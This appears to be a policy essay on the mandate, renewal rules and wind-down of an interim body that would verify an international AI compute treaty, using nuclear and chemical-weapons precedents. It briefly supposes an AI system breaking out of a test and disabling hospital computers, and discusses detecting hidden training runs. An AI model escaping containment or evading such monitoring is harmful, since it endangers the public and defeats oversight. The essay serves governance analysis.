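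The least likely but most dangerous outcome is that the evaluators develop the capabilities they are supposed to detect. If a model fails to carry out a cyberattack, they have to consider whether it lacks the ability or they prompted it badly. They give it better instructions, connect it to hacking tools, and perhaps train it on examples of successful attacks. Each step makes the test more informative but also makes the model more dangerous. After several years, the body might have one of the world's best collections of methods for making ordinary models dangerous, and staff who left would know how those methods worked.

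Harmless tasks, such as breaking the invented cipher in the proposed proficiency test, would avoid most of this. But a model's performance on an invented cipher may not show whether it can attack a real network, so somebody will have to run some dangerous tests. National institutes with secure facilities are better placed to run them. The interim body could check the institutes' methods on harmless tasks and receive only the results of the dangerous tests, although the United States and China would then each have to trust tests that the other had run.

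## How to limit an interim body's life and mandate

The test-ban commission has no fixed end date. Under paragraph 21 of the 1996 resolution that created it, the commission lasts until the treaty's first conference of parties ends. That conference must open within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force, which requires ratification by all 44 states named in the treaty, so the commission cannot end before they have all ratified. An interim AI body could avoid this with a fixed term, but that would give anyone who wanted to close it a known date to aim for.

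The founders did not plan for the treaty to fail. Under paragraph 20 of the resolution, the commission's property, debts and functions pass to the permanent organisation at the first conference. The resolution does not say who would get the data and equipment if that conference never met, or whether members could vote to close the commission. The founders probably saw no need to settle these questions. *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg* (Koplow, 2017) cites a study that says most negotiators did not imagine a delay of more than a few years.

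### What the Article XIV conferences can do

The negotiators allowed for some delay. If the CTBT is not in force three years after it opened for signature, the states that have ratified it can meet under Article XIV to look for ways to speed up ratification. States that have only signed may attend as observers. The first conference took place in Vienna in October 1999, the month the US Senate rejected the treaty, and 92 states adopted its final declaration, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CTBT Article XIV Conferences*. The fourteenth conference was held in 2025.

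The conferences let governments announce ratifications, urge the missing states to ratify, and choose countries to lobby them, such as Norway and Panama after the 2023 conference. But the conferences work by consensus, and Koplow notes that they cannot change the entry-into-force rule. The parties cannot amend the treaty either, because its amendment procedure applies only once it is in force. By 2015, after nine conferences, Koplow counted 36 ratifications among the 44 named states. Five conferences later the number is 35, because Russia has revoked its ratification.

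Koplow proposes a second treaty, in which willing states would apply the test ban among themselves without waiting for the rest. There is a precedent from 1994, when governments rewrote the seabed-mining rules of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention after dozens of states had ratified it but before it took effect. Koplow admits the method is cumbersome. It would also allow the willing states to inspect only one another, so it would not have settled the American accusation against China unless both countries had joined.

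Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid needing a second treaty by letting each state waive the entry-into-force conditions for itself. The 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America has such a clause, and the test-ban negotiators considered one.

### Three mandates with an end

According to USIP's *Geneva Deal I*, Iran agreed with six world powers in November 2013 to halt the most sensitive parts of its nuclear programme and accept more inspections in return for modest relief from sanctions. This first step was to last six months, "renewable by mutual consent", according to the text hosted by OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office. The parties extended it several times before reaching a final deal in July 2015, almost 20 months after the interim one.

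Either side could have let the interim deal lapse, but Iran would have lost its sanctions relief and the six powers would have lost the halt in Iran's programme. The inspectors' jobs did not depend on the renewals, because they worked for the IAEA, a permanent agency that already had an inspection agreement with Iran.

The OPCW and the United Nations ran a joint mission in Syria that ended once it had finished a specific task. On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people. By 27 September, the OPCW's Executive Council had adopted a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. The mission mainly oversaw the removal of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared. The last of them left the country in June 2014, and the mission closed at the end of that September.

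The joint mission could close on time because its members could check whether the declared chemicals were gone. It was much harder to establish whether Syria had declared everything. *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, 2017) describes samples that pointed to undeclared nerve agents, and explanations from Syria that OPCW staff found implausible. The OPCW had set up a separate team in April 2014 to examine the declaration, and that team continued its work after the mission closed. If the mission had been the only body with inspectors in Syria, closing it on time would have been a serious mistake.

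The Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism in August 2015, with American and Russian support, to identify who was carrying out chemical attacks in Syria. In 2016 its investigators blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks and the Islamic State for one. Russia, Syria's ally, disputed the findings. That autumn Russia indicated privately that it would veto a straightforward renewal, according to Security Council Report's *Syria* (2016). The council extended the mandate for a few weeks to allow more talks, then renewed it for a year.

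The Security Council failed to renew the Joint Investigative Mechanism's mandate in 2017. Russia vetoed a one-year extension on 24 October, when 11 members voted in favour and two against (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*). Two days later the investigators blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun. Rival American and Russian draft resolutions both failed on 16 November. The next evening, hours before the mandate expired, Russia vetoed a Japanese proposal for a 30-day extension that 12 of the council's 15 members supported. Ukraine's ambassador said the work would now have to start from scratch (United Nations, *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism*, 2017).

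Russia said the investigation had fundamental flaws, and Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* reports that it wanted substantial reforms before any extension. Some of the criticism may have been sincere, but Russia lost little by closing the investigation, whereas every party to the Iran deal would have lost something by letting it lapse. An end date is safer when the states able to block a renewal would lose something they value by doing so. For example, an AI body could give the United States and China chip counts from trial sites in each other's territory, but only while its term lasted.

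The OPCW's own fact-finding team in Syria continued after the veto because it did not need the Security Council's permission. In June 2018 the Chemical Weapons Convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for attacks, a decision Russia opposed but could not veto.

### Who has to win the vote

The rule for renewal matters more than the length of the term. Suppose an AI body has 30 members and all of them vote.

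| Rule at the end of a term | If the vote fails | Votes needed to close the body |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal by consensus | It closes | 1 |
| Renewal by two thirds | It closes | 11 |
| Renewal by simple majority | It closes | 15 |
| Automatic renewal unless a majority objects | It continues | 16 |
| Automatic renewal unless two thirds object | It continues | 20 |

Renewal by a two-thirds vote is a better rule for an interim body than automatic renewal, provided the vote takes place well before the term ends. The body's supporters then have to explain every few years why it should continue, and a single hostile government cannot close it. Automatic renewal also protects the body well, but it makes it easy for members to let a failing one continue, because few governments would spend time persuading 15 others to close something that costs them a few million dollars a year.

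The term also has to be long enough for the body to do some work. If hiring takes six months, training takes 20 weeks and staff start looking for other jobs six months before the end, a two-year term leaves about seven months of full activity. A three-year term leaves about 19 months.

### Limits on the work itself

An end date does not stop a body from taking on the wrong work in the meantime. The test-ban resolution defines the commission's mandate loosely. It introduces most of the commission's tasks with "inter alia", and an appendix calls its list of verification tasks illustrative. This let the commission respond to needs its founders had not foreseen, but a member that objects to a new activity cannot easily show that the activity is outside the mandate.

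Under a closed task list, the staff could do only what was on the list. Members of an AI body would have to vote before it tried a new kind of monitoring, which could slow it down badly in a field that changes every few months. They could reduce the delay by defining tasks by purpose. For example, they could write "test ways to measure the size of a training run" instead of "test power meters", so that the task would cover devices that nobody has invented yet.

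Bans on particular functions can be stricter, since there are few things an interim body should never do. It should not license models, rule on whether a state has complied, pass members' data to export-control or intelligence agencies, or make models more dangerous to test them. Two thirds of the members could add a task, but lifting a ban should require all of them. Otherwise, a two-thirds majority that wanted to give the body a banned power could lift the ban in the same vote.

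Reviews between renewals are useful if something other than a set date can trigger them. Each trigger needs a numerical threshold and a defined consequence, because members who only have to "consider" a problem can put off acting on it for years. They could instead agree that the staff will stop spending money on an outdated method 180 days after the trigger unless two thirds vote to keep it.

Independent auditors could supply some of these numbers. The test-ban commission must have its financial statements independently audited every year. Those audits show how the money was spent, but not whether the stations work. For an AI body, auditors could also run the ten yearly trials with hidden training runs and report how many the analysts found. Suppose a review were triggered if the analysts found fewer than seven in each of two successive years. A method that detects 80 per cent of such runs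 would have a 1.5 per cent chance of triggering a review after the first two years, while one that detects half of them would have a 69 per cent chance.

The founders should also decide what happens to the body's materials if it closes. Published manuals and harmless test questions could go to national institutes. Register entries could go back to whoever supplied them, with American and Chinese engineers watching the staff wipe the body's copies. Secret detection methods are harder to handle, because deleting them would mean starting again and leaving them with one government would help it to cheat. The body could encrypt a single copy and split the key between the United States and China, so that neither could open it alone.

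Closing the body also costs money. Six months' pay for 200 specialists earning $180,000 a year would come to $18 million, so the body should set aside $6 million a year during a three-year term. Without this reserve, some members might vote for renewal just to avoid the bill.

### A six-year mandate

Suppose 30 states, including the United States and China, sign an AI treaty on 1 January 2028. The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations and takes effect 180 days after 15 signatories, including the United States and China, have ratified it. On the day they sign, the states also set up an interim body with a closed list of tasks and subject to the four bans described above.

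| Date | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | First three-year term begins | |
| Every quarter | Staff measure how much computing power it takes to match a reference model | If it has fallen tenfold, members review the compute limit within 90 days |
| Tenth ratification | Members review every method and the compute limit, and release money for inspectors | As with the two-part budget in The Hague |
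| 30 June 2030 | Vote on a second term | 20 of 30 votes; if it fails, members can try again until December |
| 31 December 2030 | First term ends | |
| 30 June 2033 | Vote on the body's future | Start the treaty among willing states, become a research body, or close |
| 31 December 2033 | Second term ends | No third term in the same form |

The measurements have to be quarterly. If the computing power needed falls threefold a year, it would be down ninefold on 1 January 2030, just short of the trigger, and a yearly measurement would not set off the review until 2031, when the fall would be 27-fold. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress.

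At the 2033 vote, the treaty could start among willing states only if they included both the United States and China. Each would therefore have a veto, much like the 44 states that must ratify the test-ban treaty before it takes effect, but neither could use it to prolong the interim body indefinitely. If none of the three options won two thirds of the vote, the body would become a small research organisation for two years and then close.

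#### If states ratify quickly

Suppose the tenth state ratifies on 1 March 2029 and the fifteenth on 1 September. The treaty would take effect on 28 February 2030, and the interim body would hand over after the first conference of parties, before a vote on renewing its mandate is due.

The compute trigger would be almost useless in this case. When the treaty took effect, developers would need less than a tenth of the computing power they had needed at signature, but the last quarterly measurement would have shown a fall only to a ninth. If members corrected the limit for the changes so far at the tenth-ratification review, it would be about three times too high when the treaty took effect, instead of nearly 11 times.

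If the treaty took slightly longer, the body could close before its inspectors were needed. If the fifteenth state ratified in October 2030 and the renewal vote had failed, the body would close in December, four months too early. The resolution should therefore provide that once enough states have ratified the treaty, the body's term is automatically extended until the first conference ends.

#### If the treaty stalls

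Suppose only 12 states have ratified by June 2030. Members vote 22 to eight to renew the body because many hope the other states will ratify. Three years later, China has ratified but the United States has not, so the treaty cannot take effect among the willing states. Seventeen members vote for a research body and 13 for closure. Neither option gets the 20 votes it needs, so the default applies. The body returns its register entries, removes its devices from working data centres and keeps a quarter of its budget. That would be about $35 million if it started with as much as the test-ban commission.

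This is better than another thirty years of uncertainty, but it would not bring the treaty any closer. The threat of closure puts pressure mainly on governments that value the body. A US government that disliked the treaty would be content to wait until December 2033. China and the other ratifiers could apply the limit without the United States, but this would restrict their own developers while American companies remained unrestricted.

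Six years may also be too long. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI systems will automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033, so the most important changes could happen before the final vote. A four-year limit would bring the decision forward, but it may leave too little time to agree on verification. Negotiators took until 1990 to agree on how to verify the 1974 limit on nuclear tests. The review triggers are more useful here than the end date because they can force a decision in any year.

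#### If there is a serious incident

Suppose that in March 2031 an AI system breaks out of a test in one member's data centre and disables hospital computers in four countries. Twenty-four members want the interim body to find out who was responsible. The body cannot accuse a state, because it is not allowed to rule on compliance. But two thirds of the members could still give it an emergency task for 180 days, such as recovering records from the data centre, if the host agreed.

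Members could leave assigning blame to a separate panel with its own end date. The Syrian case supports this division, because the OPCW kept its inspectors and laboratory when Russia ended the investigation that named culprits. An AI body that accused the United States or China would risk losing access to data centres there, along with its trials and training.

The mandate would work less well if the incident happened in May 2030, a month before the renewal vote. The host and ten allies could then close the body, perhaps before the staff had finished their report. The resolution could prevent this by extending the term until any emergency task is finished. But a majority could then prolong an unwanted body by declaring one emergency after another, so the clause should allow only one such extension per term.

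If the host refused access, the staff could do little except report it. Frightened governments might then want a body that could enter any data centre and order companies to stop training. The host could veto giving the interim body those powers, because lifting a ban takes all 30 votes, but the other 29 members could set up a new body with those powers and hire the same staff. The new body would still have no more right to enter the host's data centres than the old one.
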